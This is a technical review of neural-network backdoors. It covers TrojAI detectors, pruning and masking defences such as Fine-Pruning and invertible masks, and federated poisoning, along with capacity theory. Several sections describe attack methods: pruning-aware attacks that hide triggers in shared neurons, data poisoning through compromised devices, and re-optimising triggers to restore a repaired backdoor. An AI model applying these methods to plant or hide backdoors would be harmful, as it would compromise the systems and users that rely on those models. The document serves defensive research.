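The detector was right 69.73% of the time in the first round of the TrojAI competition and 82.41% in the second. Each round had about a thousand networks, half of them backdoored, so guessing would give 50%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it averages the best result for each of three architectures after trials of 31 pruning configurations.

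Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bajcsy and Majurski do not retrain after pruning, so their measurements reflect the weights of the delivered network. However, it is hard to tell why the measurements differ between clean and backdoored networks. Some filters may serve only the backdoor, so that deleting them does not reduce clean accuracy, or the backdoor may have changed filters that the clean task also uses. Either would alter the pattern of accuracies, and the regression uses only that pattern.

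In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) detect backdoors without pruning or running the network. They flatten each network's weights into a list and train a linear classifier to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. To keep this manageable, they use only the 1,000 weights that best distinguish the two groups in a set of labelled networks. If all the networks started from the same pretrained model, they first subtract that model's weights, leaving only the changes.

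When two networks are trained from scratch, weights at the same position in each may be unrelated, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders a network's weights without changing its behaviour. Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the values in each tensor, or block of weights, from smallest to largest.

The detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, and from 0.54 to 0.87 on simple digit classifiers. It usually lowered the AUC slightly for networks fine-tuned from a common starting model, because the positions were already comparable.

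Sorting the weights destroys all information about which neuron each one belongs to, and the detector still works. In those networks, a backdoor can therefore be detected from the values in each block, without knowing how they connect. The AUC can't show whether the trace comes from a few unusual weights or from slight changes to thousands. Huster and colleagues found in one round that average weight size identified backdoored networks no better than chance, so the trace is not simply larger weights, even though one might expect them in networks that respond strongly to a small trigger.

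One detector from TrojAI does point to a location. Reese and colleagues report that in the final layer of many backdoored image classifiers, the weights leading to the target class have an unusually large sum. The network has to classify any image as the target class when the trigger is present, so that class must respond to a wider range of features than the others. The network also needs these weights for its clean task, because it uses them to recognise genuine members of the class.

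A weight-based detector's accuracy depends on the labelled networks used to train it, and Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50. The table compares their unsorted detector with two other approaches from TrojAI, using AUC figures from Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues. The weight-statistics detector uses summaries such as the mean and spread of the weights in each layer.

| TrojAI round | Linear classifier on weights | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
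|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | not reported | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | not reported | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In round 13, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier's performance fell almost to chance, while trigger inversion still worked. New triggers alone don't always defeat weight analysis, since the sorted version performed well on them in a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs, so some of the detectors' success may have come from recognising how the organisers had trained the networks.

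Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, but degrades badly on large, complex ones. It also gives only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce the trigger as evidence. One of the programme's teams suggested screening with weight analysis first, then confirming the result with trigger inversion. The programme largely did not examine models with more than about seven billion parameters, which include today's leading systems.

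Their explanation for the decline is spare capacity. If a network needs nearly all its capacity for a hard task, adding a backdoor requires conspicuous changes to the weights. A large network with an easy task can accommodate the backdoor through many small changes, which are difficult to tell from ordinary variation. Pruning could isolate a backdoor that sat in a few idle weights, but on this account spare capacity lets the backdoor spread across many.

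The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. One TrojAI team found that, with the dataset and trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. In the hardest task of round 9, Huster and colleagues similarly did better on two smaller or simpler language models than on the larger RoBERTa. But larger models also give the detector more features, so it needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the decline in accuracy.

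## Recovering a clean subnetwork from a backdoored network

A defender may be able to repair a backdoored network by deleting a few of its parts. This requires the network and some clean images, but not the trigger or the poisoned data. One paper introducing such a method reports that deleting 41 of a network's several thousand filters reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

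In wider tests, though, most of the pruning methods leave many backdoors working. Even a successful repair shows only that the backdoor needed the deleted filters, not that they would have been unused in a network trained on clean data.

### Deleting the neurons that stay quiet

Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor consists of such neurons, a defender can find them without the trigger, because they will be nearly silent on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues built the pruning step of *Fine-Pruning* on this idea:

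1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is a whole channel.)
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and keep deleting until it has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell on all three tasks tested. For face recognition, where the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, it fell from 99% to 0%. It fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for street signs with a sticky note. Any wrong answer counts as a success in the street-sign attack, so its ASR is harder to reduce to zero.

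The deletions went through roughly three phases. At first nothing changed, because the quietest neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. ASR then dropped sharply while clean accuracy held, but only once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Finally, clean accuracy dropped too. Many of the deleted neurons probably did nothing and went first only because they were the quietest, so the backdoor didn't necessarily occupy most of the layer. But only someone with the trigger can measure ASR, so the defender has to delete a lot of neurons without seeing any benefit.

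Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned network by retraining it briefly on clean data. The table gives the ASR remaining after each treatment.

| Task | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Street signs | 35% | 92% | 29% |

One explanation for the weak results of fine-tuning alone is that gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates that neuron. Clean data doesn't activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning on it leaves their weights unchanged.

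The face-recognition result doesn't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely, which should have been impossible if it consisted of neurons that clean faces never activated. Presumably, at least part of it depended on weights that also processed clean faces. The neurons may have had low average activation on clean faces without being completely inactive.

### An attack that avoids the idle neurons

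Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack defeats this defence by training the backdoor into neurons that the clean task already uses. The defender first deletes idle decoy neurons, which has no effect, and every later deletion damages the clean task. In the face-recognition network, the attack success rate (ASR) didn't fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. In the spoken-digit network, bringing ASR down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

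The same neurons can serve both tasks because the strength of their activation can carry information. In these networks, a neuron can output any number from zero upwards. If a neuron outputs 1 for a stop sign and 5 for a sign with the trigger, later layers can use the 1 to recognise stop signs and react to the trigger only when the output is far above 1. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs would normally activate. In both cases, the backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs also use, so there is no separate backdoor neuron to delete.

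The attack is weaker against the full defence, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Clean data now activates the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change them. The full defence cut the attack success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits and to 37% for street signs.

This attacker controlled the whole training process and set out to avoid the idle neurons. Ordinary poisoning sometimes avoids them unintentionally, as *Temporal Poisoning* found in spiking networks, so a defender can't assume that a backdoor will be in the idle neurons.

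### Learning which parts to remove

Later methods use gradient descent to learn the mask. The defender has only clean images, and the backdoored network already does well on those, so a mask that keeps the whole network would score almost perfectly. Each method therefore disturbs the network or its inputs in a way that should trigger the backdoor behavior, then looks for a mask that makes the disturbance harmless.

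Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, disturbs the weights. As Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, describe it, the method rescales each neuron's weights w and bias b by small amounts δ and ξ, chosen to make the network do as badly as possible on clean pictures:

max over δ, ξ of average loss(f(x; (1 + δ) ∘ w, (1 + ξ) ∘ b), y),

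where every entry of δ and ξ lies between −ε and ε. Under this treatment, a backdoored network tends to give the target class for clean pictures, presumably because strengthening the neurons that already push towards that class is an efficient way to cause errors. The method then learns a mask m with one entry per neuron by minimising

α · loss(f(x; m ∘ w, b), y) + β · max over δ, ξ of loss(f(x; (m + δ) ∘ w, (1 + ξ) ∘ b), y).

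The first term preserves performance on the clean task, and the second favours masks that remove the neurons that make the network fragile. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold.

Chai and Chen tested the method on a ResNet-18 with the patch attack from *BadNets*. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, it cut ASR from 97.9% to 11.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.4%. Like Chen and colleagues, they count ASR over all pictures, so the floor is about 10%. With only ten pictures, ASR was still 33% and clean accuracy fell to 60%. The disturbed network no longer favoured the target class, so the method had little information to use. The method also damaged small networks. Removing one attack from a six-layer VGG classifier cut clean accuracy from 86% to 58%, even with 5,000 clean pictures.

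Chai and Chen's own method, Adversarial Weight Masking, disturbs the pictures instead of the weights. It looks for a single pattern Δ that causes errors when added to every picture, and learns a mask over the individual weights θ that makes the pattern harmless:

min over m of α · loss(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β · max over Δ of loss(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁.

A limit on the total size of Δ keeps the pattern small, and the last term pushes the mask values down. The search for Δ resembles trigger inversion but doesn't require a suspected target class. It may find the attacker's trigger or another pattern with a similar effect.

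With one clean image per class, ten in total, this reduced the attack success rate to between 8.7% and 10.7% for five attacks, about the rate expected from a clean network. It also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points.

In one comparison, Chai and Chen kept Wu and Wang's perturbation but masked weights instead of neurons. With ten images and the *BadNets* patch, this lowered ASR from 34% to 10% and raised clean accuracy from 53% to 73%. One would expect this if many neurons serve both the clean task and the backdoor.

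But the new mask was also soft, with values anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.7 weakens a weight without deleting it, so the result isn't strictly a subnetwork. With a separate value for each of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, the procedure has almost as much freedom as fine-tuning. The improvement might come from the finer mask or from being able to weaken weights without deleting them.

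### Damaging the clean task to expose the backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, proposed, starts by making the network worse.

1. Train all the weights to increase the error on a few hundred clean pictures, until accuracy is at chance.
2. Hold the damaged weights fixed and learn a mask over whole filters that reduces the error on the same pictures.
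3. Return to the original, undamaged network and delete the filters with low mask values.

The network produced by the first step tends to predict the target class even for clean images, so a high ASR would be poor evidence that the trigger still works. The winning trojan ticket has the same problem. The final step avoids this problem by deleting filters from the delivered network, which is known to respond to the trigger.

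Li, Lyu and colleagues think the second step identifies backdoor filters because the network reuses them to replace the lost clean features. A simpler explanation may be that the damaged network predicts the target class too often, so turning down the filters that push its output towards that class quickly reduces its error. Under either explanation, the damage is necessary, since learning the mask on the undamaged network didn't lower ASR.

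With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 92.2%. For the *BadNets* patch, it deleted 41 filters, about 1% of those in ResNet-18. For an attack designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, it deleted 155. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deleted 199 filters against that same attack and still left an ASR of 75%.

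The method has trouble when the attacker poisons 1% or less of the training data, and with compact architectures such as EfficientNet. Against some attacks, increasing the clean data from 500 to 5,000 images lowered clean accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30%, possibly because the additional images led the method to delete clean filters as well.

In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) first deleted one filter at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered only to the backdoor, some only to the clean task, some to both, and some to neither. They call the filters that mattered to both "hybrid" filters. So even in networks with ordinary backdoors, the two tasks share some filters. Li, Jiang and Yi assume that separate weights inside a hybrid filter serve the two tasks, but measurements of whole filters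 are too coarse to establish this.

They also found that backdoor filters usually had larger weights than clean filters of the same importance to the clean task. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues' magnitude pruning was kind to the backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi use the excess weight to find the filters to remove. Their main step learns a mask by minimising

loss(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + λ Σ mᵢ‖θᵢ‖,

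where ‖θᵢ‖ is the size of filter i's weights. The penalty makes it expensive to keep a large filter unless the clean task needs it.

Some attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights, which would escape the penalty. The method therefore first degrades the network's performance on the clean task, much as Reconstructive Neuron Pruning does, and learns a second mask on the original network to protect the most important clean filters. Deleting 30 filters per network reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% to 4%. Averaging the results for individual attacks gives a drop in clean accuracy of 0.7 percentage points, although the paper's text reports 2.19.

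Li, Jiang and Yi found that a backdoor using the *BadNets* patch was harder to remove when it had been learned from fewer poisoned pictures. With 2,500 poisoned pictures, removal lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and left an ASR of 0.4%. With 250, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points and left an ASR of 10.4%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a lightly trained backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean features.

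### A mask whose inverse keeps the backdoor

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) train a pair of masks. One keeps the clean task and removes the backdoor, and its inverse keeps the backdoor and removes the clean task. The inverse mask adds evidence that the two tasks have separate parts, because deleting filters until the backdoor fails doesn't show whether the deleted filters can run the backdoor.

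The inverse can't simply keep everything that the first mask deletes. Both subnetworks need an unbroken path from input to output, and a handful of deleted filters wouldn't provide one. Dunnett and colleagues therefore let the two subnetworks share most of their filters. Each filter gets two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number s sets how far the subnetworks share it, and a decides which of them keeps it if they don't. The filter's values in the two masks are

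mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s · σ(k(½ − a)),
inverse = σ(k(½ − a)) + s · σ(k(a − ½)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and k is 20, which makes σ close to a switch between 0 and 1. If s is 1, both expressions equal 1 and both subnetworks keep the filter. If s is 0, the mask keeps the filter when a is near 1, and the inverse keeps it when a is near 0. In the experiments, between 0.2% and 13% of filters ended up unshared.

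Training begins by choosing masks so that the main subnetwork classifies clean pictures correctly and the inverse one doesn't. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean picture, find a change that alters the full network's answer and produces the same wrong answer in the inverse subnetwork. The inverse subnetwork lacks some of the filters that the clean task needs, so such a change should tend to work through the backdoor.
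2. Adjust the masks so that the main subnetwork classifies the altered pictures correctly, while the inverse one still gets them wrong.

Some evidence suggests that this method finds the real backdoor. In most cases the changes pushed images into the attacker's target class more often than chance, although the method isn't given the target class. The final ASR was lower in cases where this happened more often.

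That is still weaker than showing that the network already contained a backdoor subnetwork. The inverse subnetwork is trained to respond to artificial changes, so the same training might produce a similar subnetwork from a clean network by exploiting natural shortcuts. Applying the attacker's real trigger to the inverse subnetwork would be a more direct test, especially if the same procedure were also run on a clean network for comparison.

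The method can also be sensitive to the penalty in its training objective that limits how many filters the masks separate. For an attack that generates a different patch for each picture, ASR was 1.1% at the default penalty of 10, but 52% at 15 and 88% at 20. A defender would need to measure ASR to notice the difference.

### How well the methods work in wider tests

Most results so far come from the inventors of each method, who tested it on a few networks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 pruning and fine-tuning methods on eight attacks, three datasets and four architectures, in 122,236 experiments. None of the newer pruning methods improved on the median performance of Fine-Pruning, which was then six years old. This may be partly because Fine-Pruning also retrains the network, while many of the newer methods only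 prune it.

Their 2025 paper on invertible masks used the same attacks, datasets and architectures. The table gives its median results for 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. The accuracy figures are the share of the original clean accuracy that the network lost. The table includes FT-SAM for comparison, a fine-tuning method that searches for weights that still perform well when they change slightly.

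| Method | Remaining ASR (2 / 10 / 100) | Clean accuracy lost (2 / 10 / 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% / 6.0% / 12.4% | 3.2% / 6.2% / 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4% / 25.2% / 16.7% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Adversarial Weight Masking | 79.0% / 74.7% / 66.5% | 0% / 0% / 0.4% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1% / 80.6% / 80.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% / 4.7% / 4.2% | 17.3% / 9.8% / 6.5% |
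| FT-SAM | 4.6% / 4.8% / 3.3% | 19.0% / 3.6% / 0.0% |

In the wider comparison, Adversarial Weight Masking and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left most backdoors working, although the papers that introduced them had reported an attack success rate of about 10% or less in most tests. The comparison included conditions in which Li, Lyu and colleagues already knew that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did badly, such as a poisoning rate of only 1% and compact architectures. It also used settings tuned for other networks. Better settings might have helped, but a real defender would have the same trouble finding them.

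Invertible masks removed far more of the backdoors but also damaged the clean task, even with 100 images per class. If the backdoor had its own filters, a good enough mask could remove it without this damage. The damage doesn't prove that the backdoor shares filters with the clean task, since the method may have deleted some clean filters by mistake. But Dunnett and colleagues point to more direct evidence from an earlier pruning method, where measurements showed that most filters responded to the trigger to some extent and that the filters didn't fall into two distinct groups.

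The hardest attacks to remove in the 2024 comparison were Blended, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, and SSBA, which adds a barely visible pattern that differs from picture to picture. Most methods also had very uneven results against the simple BadNets patch. Invertible masks did especially badly against it on ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, where its ASR was still 90% with ten clean pictures per class and 63% with a hundred. In the same tests, the ASR of two attacks more elaborate than BadNets fell below 4%, so a simple trigger isn't always the easiest to remove.

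### Whether the backdoor is really gone

A low ASR means that the original trigger rarely produces the attacker's answer, but the trigger can still lower the network's accuracy. With 100 clean pictures per class, invertible masks left a median ASR of 4%, but accuracy on triggered pictures was 21% below the network's original clean accuracy. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a trigger that covers the whole picture makes it harder to recognise. The rest may occur because the trigger still disturbs the network without steering it to one class.

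An attacker may also be able to restore the backdoor by adjusting the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues tested this on ten repaired traffic-sign networks for each of three defences. The simulated attacker could query the repaired network without limit and used its output probabilities to find an additional change for each triggered picture. These changes raised ASR to between 19% and 98% in the networks repaired with invertible masks, and above 50% in six of the ten. FT-SAM did about as badly, at 44% to 94%. SAU, which retrains the network on artificial triggered pictures, resisted the attack better, at 0.4% to 71%.

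It's unclear how much of the recovered ASR comes from the old backdoor, so the result doesn't show that most of the backdoor survived the repair. Attackers can often fool ordinary image classifiers with carefully optimised changes, and the experiment didn't include networks that never had a backdoor for comparison.

Another test would be to retrain a repaired network on a few poisoned pictures and measure how quickly ASR recovers. A fast recovery would suggest that the repair had cut the trigger's path to the output but left the rest of the backdoor, such as a detector for the patch, in place. A company that repaired such a network and then kept training it on data from the internet might accidentally restore the backdoor if that data included even a few poisoned pictures.

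This test would need a clean network for comparison too. In the cats-and-dogs network from the first section, deleting the two weights that lead from the trigger input t reduces ASR to zero. Putting back the weight from t to neuron B restores the whole backdoor, because B is still connected to the output. But a network that had never had a backdoor would also need only one new weight to gain one. It would already have neuron A for recognising dogs, and a weight from t to A would make it answer "dog" whenever the trigger was present. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of an incomplete repair only if a clean network learns the same backdoor more slowly.

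### Why removal doesn't show that the neurons were spare

A collapse in ASR shows that the deleted set of filters was necessary for the backdoor. This is a fairly weak claim, because the set would still be necessary if irrelevant filters were added to it. The number of deleted filters also depends on the method. For the *BadNets* patch on ResNet-18, Adversarial Neuron Pruning deleted 94 filters, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning 41 and magnitude-based pruning 30, and each brought ASR below 1%. None of these counts measures the size of the backdoor, because cutting its path through the network in one place is enough to block it.

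If clean accuracy also holds, the deleted filters were separate too, but not necessarily spare. Accuracy after retraining doesn't show whether they were spare either. Liu and colleagues' street-sign network improved from 84.9% to 87.3% on clean inputs after pruning and fine-tuning, which shows that it had more neurons than it needed. But fine-tuning lets the remaining neurons take over functions of the deleted ones, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor had occupied the surplus.

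The pruning-aware attack provides better evidence, because it keeps the backdoor out of the neurons that training on clean data had left idle. In the last convolutional layer of the finished face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons were idle for both clean and triggered faces, yet the backdoor worked almost perfectly without them.

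## Whether sparse networks still learn backdoors from poisoned data

Removing parameters that the clean task doesn't use has so far not prevented networks from learning backdoors. Image classifiers with 70% of their channels or 75% of their weights removed have learned triggers about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that backdoors don't need those unused parameters.

A sparse network could end up with a backdoor in three ways, and each needs its own experiment.

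- The trained weights carry it. A pruned network that trained on poisoned data responds to the trigger. Several experiments have found this.
- The mask alone carries it. Someone finds a mask using poisoned data, throws away the trained weights, retrains on clean data, and the backdoor returns. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.
- A network that was sparse before training learns the trigger from poisoned data. One experiment comes close to testing this, and the network did learn it.

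### Tickets drawn from poisoned training

*Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that train on phones and other small devices. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared network on its own private data, and a server averages the results. The server never sees the data, so an attacker who controls a few devices can poison their data. The LotteryFL method reduces the work by giving each device a pruned network.

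Yin and colleagues used early-bird tickets, which come from pruning a network early in training instead of after many complete runs. Their masks removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the channels. They poisoned 5% of the training data with a 4 by 4 pixel trigger, either a white square or a random pattern, and tested the attack in ordinary rather than federated training. The table gives their results for the white square. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

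| Network and data | ASR, nothing pruned | ASR, 70% pruned | Clean accuracy at 70%, clean ticket | Clean accuracy at 70%, poisoned ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 90.6% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 93.1% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 89.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

Pruning did not reduce ASR. With the random pattern, ASR was above 99% in every setting.

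Each weight connects two channels, so removing 70% of the channels evenly across layers leaves about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the weights. VGG-16 has roughly 15 million weights, and 9% of that is still about five times as many as an unpruned ResNet-20 has, so these tickets may have had plenty of spare capacity. Chen and colleagues' results are a harder test because ResNet-20 is much smaller, and both its clean accuracy and ASR held up until about 90% of its weights were removed.

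The two halves of the table also describe different networks. Yin and colleagues retrained each ticket on poisoned data to measure ASR, and on clean data to measure clean accuracy. The ASR figures therefore show that a pruned network can hold a backdoor while it still trains on the trigger, but not that the backdoor survives pruning without such retraining. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence for that, because they pruned without retraining and found that ASR held up until most of a layer was gone.

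### Whether the mask alone can carry a backdoor

Yin and colleagues found tickets on poisoned data and retrained them on clean data, but reported only clean accuracy. To test the mask for a backdoor, they just needed to run the retrained tickets on triggered images as well.

Even then, the result might not have isolated the mask's effect. When nothing is pruned, the mask keeps every channel and carries no information. A network retrained on clean data from its original starting weights should then match the clean network exactly, because the team fixed all the random seeds. Yet the unpruned backdoored networks were 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate. Either the team did not retrain those networks on clean data, or some effect of the poisoned training remained in their weights. A proper test would reset every weight to its random starting value, apply the mask from the poisoned run,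 train on clean data only, and compare ASR with that of a network never exposed to the trigger.

A sparse network trained on clean data will most likely have no backdoor, because only the poisoned labels connect the patch to the target class. A mask can still store planted information. *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (2021) hides a QR code in the mask of a very sparse network as proof of ownership. Fine-tuning can't erase the code because it changes the values of weights, not which weights exist. But the owner reads the code directly from the mask, so it doesn't have to affect the network's answers. In *Silent Until Sparse* (2025), a backdoor appears only once the user prunes the network, but the attacker controls training and puts the backdoor in the weights that the mask will keep.

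A weaker effect is more plausible. A mask from poisoned training may keep connections that help the network respond to the trigger, so that it relearns the backdoor from fewer poisoned images. Someone could test this by applying masks from clean and poisoned runs and retraining the networks on data with, for example, 10, 30 and 100 poisoned images.

### How poisoning changes the mask

Yin and colleagues measured how far poisoning changes the mask. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a white-square trigger, the masks from clean and poisoned training agreed on 67% of channels when each removed 30%, and on 77% when each removed 70%. Two masks from clean training agreed on 100%. They conclude that the backdoor changes the ticket's structure.

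But the two clean runs used the same data and random seeds, so the team had done the same run twice. Any change to the data, even a harmless one, might have altered the mask just as much. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling the training data differently could lead two copies of a network to quite different solutions. A better control would change 5% of the pictures without planting a backdoor.

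Two masks that each remove a share p of the channels at random agree on p² + (1 − p)² of them, which is 58% when p is 0.3 or 0.7. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 70% pruned, the clean and white-square masks agreed on 58.25%, so they were about as similar as two random masks. The poisoned ticket still reached 90% clean accuracy. Very different masks can evidently work about equally well for the clean task, so a difference between masks is weak evidence about where the backdoor is.

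Yin and colleagues based a defence on these differences. The server compares the masks from all devices, flags the unusual ones, and fine-tunes those networks on its own clean data before averaging. In their test, ten devices each had a tenth of CIFAR-10, and the masks from the three with poisoned data were visibly less similar to the rest. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because the clean devices also had different pictures from each other.

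Yin and colleagues argue that flagging a clean device by mistake wastes only some computation. However, they report no ASR for the defended system, and real phones hold much less uniform data than ten random slices of one dataset. An honest device with unusual pictures might look like an attacker. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) found that Krum, a defence that discards updates unlike the others, never accepted updates from honest devices that had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes.

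### Networks that are sparse from the start

In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained federated networks that were sparse from the start. They trained a ResNet-9 with 6.57 million weights across 40 devices, which all started with the same random mask that kept 25% of the weights. Four of the devices belonged to attackers, who poisoned half of their own CIFAR-10 images.

The method is a defence, and it relies on the masks drifting apart:

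1. In each round, a device trains only the weights in its mask.
2. It drops the smallest of those weights and adds an equal number of new ones, choosing the ones with the largest gradients on its own data.
3. After 200 rounds, the server keeps only the weights that appear in the masks of at least 20 devices.

Attackers will probably choose weights that help with the trigger. Clean devices don't need those weights, so the final vote deletes them. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who refused to cooperate and kept the starting mask throughout.

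| Network | ASR, similar data on every device | ASR, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, no defence | 66.1% | 86.4% |
| Sparse, attackers keep the starting mask | 63.5% | 86.3% |
| Sparse, attackers update their masks | 7.1% | 3.4% |

The middle row comes closest to directly testing whether a sparse network can learn a backdoor. The attackers worked with a random quarter of the weights, shared almost all of them with the clean devices, and did nearly as well as attackers on the full network, so sparsity by itself gave almost no protection. Clean accuracy was only one or two points lower than on the full network.

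In the last row, where the attackers followed the procedure, few weights had to be removed. At the default settings, a device exchanged at most 0.01% of a layer's weights per round, so its mask could change by no more than about 2% of the layer over 200 rounds. Deleting weights within that difference was enough to disable most of the backdoor. In this network, the backdoor depended on a few weights that were largely separate from the clean task. Huang and colleagues found one filter in the last convolutional layer that belonged to an attacker's mask but not to the final one, and its strongest connection led to "horse", the target class.

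But the procedure had encouraged that separation by steering the attackers towards weights that nobody else wanted. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary federated training, the backdoor's channels no longer stood out from the rest, which they call "poison-coupling". They compared two backdoored ResNet-9 networks, one trained with federated learning and one without, by pruning the channels most sensitive to changes in their input. This worked much less well on the federated network, where reducing ASR to about 30% also reduced clean accuracy by roughly 35 percentage points. The architecture, dataset and type of attack were the same, so the difference presumably came from the training.

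A sparsity of 75% is only moderate. The only evidence at extreme sparsity comes from Chen and colleagues' SNIP tickets, and it applies here only if the team chose those masks before training. A simpler experiment would be useful, with random masks fixed before training, no federated learning, and both clean accuracy and ASR measured at every sparsity from 50% to 99%.

### Small and narrow networks

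Making a network smaller also removes spare parameters, and results from smaller networks seem to give more support to the idea that backdoors need spare capacity. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studied networks that learn to match pictures with captions. The attack never worked on networks with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and worked consistently with 30 million.

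ResNet-20 easily learns a backdoor with 274,000 weights, so a million parameters can be enough to hold one. The difference is probably due to the task. Matching millions of pictures to captions is much harder than sorting small photographs into ten classes, and a network too small for its main task may learn everything badly, including the trigger.

*Attack of the Tails* found smaller networks harder to backdoor, but they were also worse at their ordinary task, so it too can't separate a lack of spare capacity from a general lack of ability. Its backdoors respond to rare but natural inputs instead of an added patch, such as images of Southwest planes, which the attacker wants classified as trucks, or tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos. An image classifier with layers half the usual width was harder to backdoor than a wide one. The tweet classifier was easy to backdoor when it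 represented each word with 100 or 200 numbers, and harder with 50 or 25.

Counting weights is misleading here too. The tweet classifier had a vocabulary of 135,071 words, so even its smallest version had 3.4 million weights in its word table, about 12 times as many as in all of ResNet-20. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that how quickly a model learns a backdoor depends on the model's complexity, the share of poisoned data, and the size of the trigger. It varies complexity through the model's settings. In the linear classifiers it tests, these settings change how freely training can use the weights but not the number of weights, which is always one per input.

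### Room for a backdoor without idle weights

By the theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if the memorisation capacity is above zero. The full definition is as follows. Take a class H of classifiers that answer +1 or −1, a distribution D of ordinary inputs, and the correct classifier h*. The class can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, such that for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, some classifier h in H satisfies both

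h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and
Pr[ h(x) = h*(x) ] = 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorisation capacity of a hypothesis class is the largest number of extra groups of inputs that the class can label arbitrarily without changing its labels on ordinary data. For a backdoor, each group must be one that an allowed trigger could produce, such as all cat pictures with a certain patch.

A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. These results assume that the learner fits its training set perfectly, including the poisoned examples, and that the trigger doesn't change the input's true class.

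Pruning cannot raise the capacity, since the full network can compute everything the pruned one can. But to rule out an attack, pruning would have to reduce the capacity to zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that from removing idle weights. A larger capacity allows more backdoors at once, but it doesn't mean that an attack is easier.

The paper's examples show that capacity can depend heavily on the data even when the number of weights is fixed. A linear classifier with d inputs has d weights. If the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s, because the clean data don't constrain the classifier in the unused directions. If the clean data fill a solid region instead, the capacity is zero for classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

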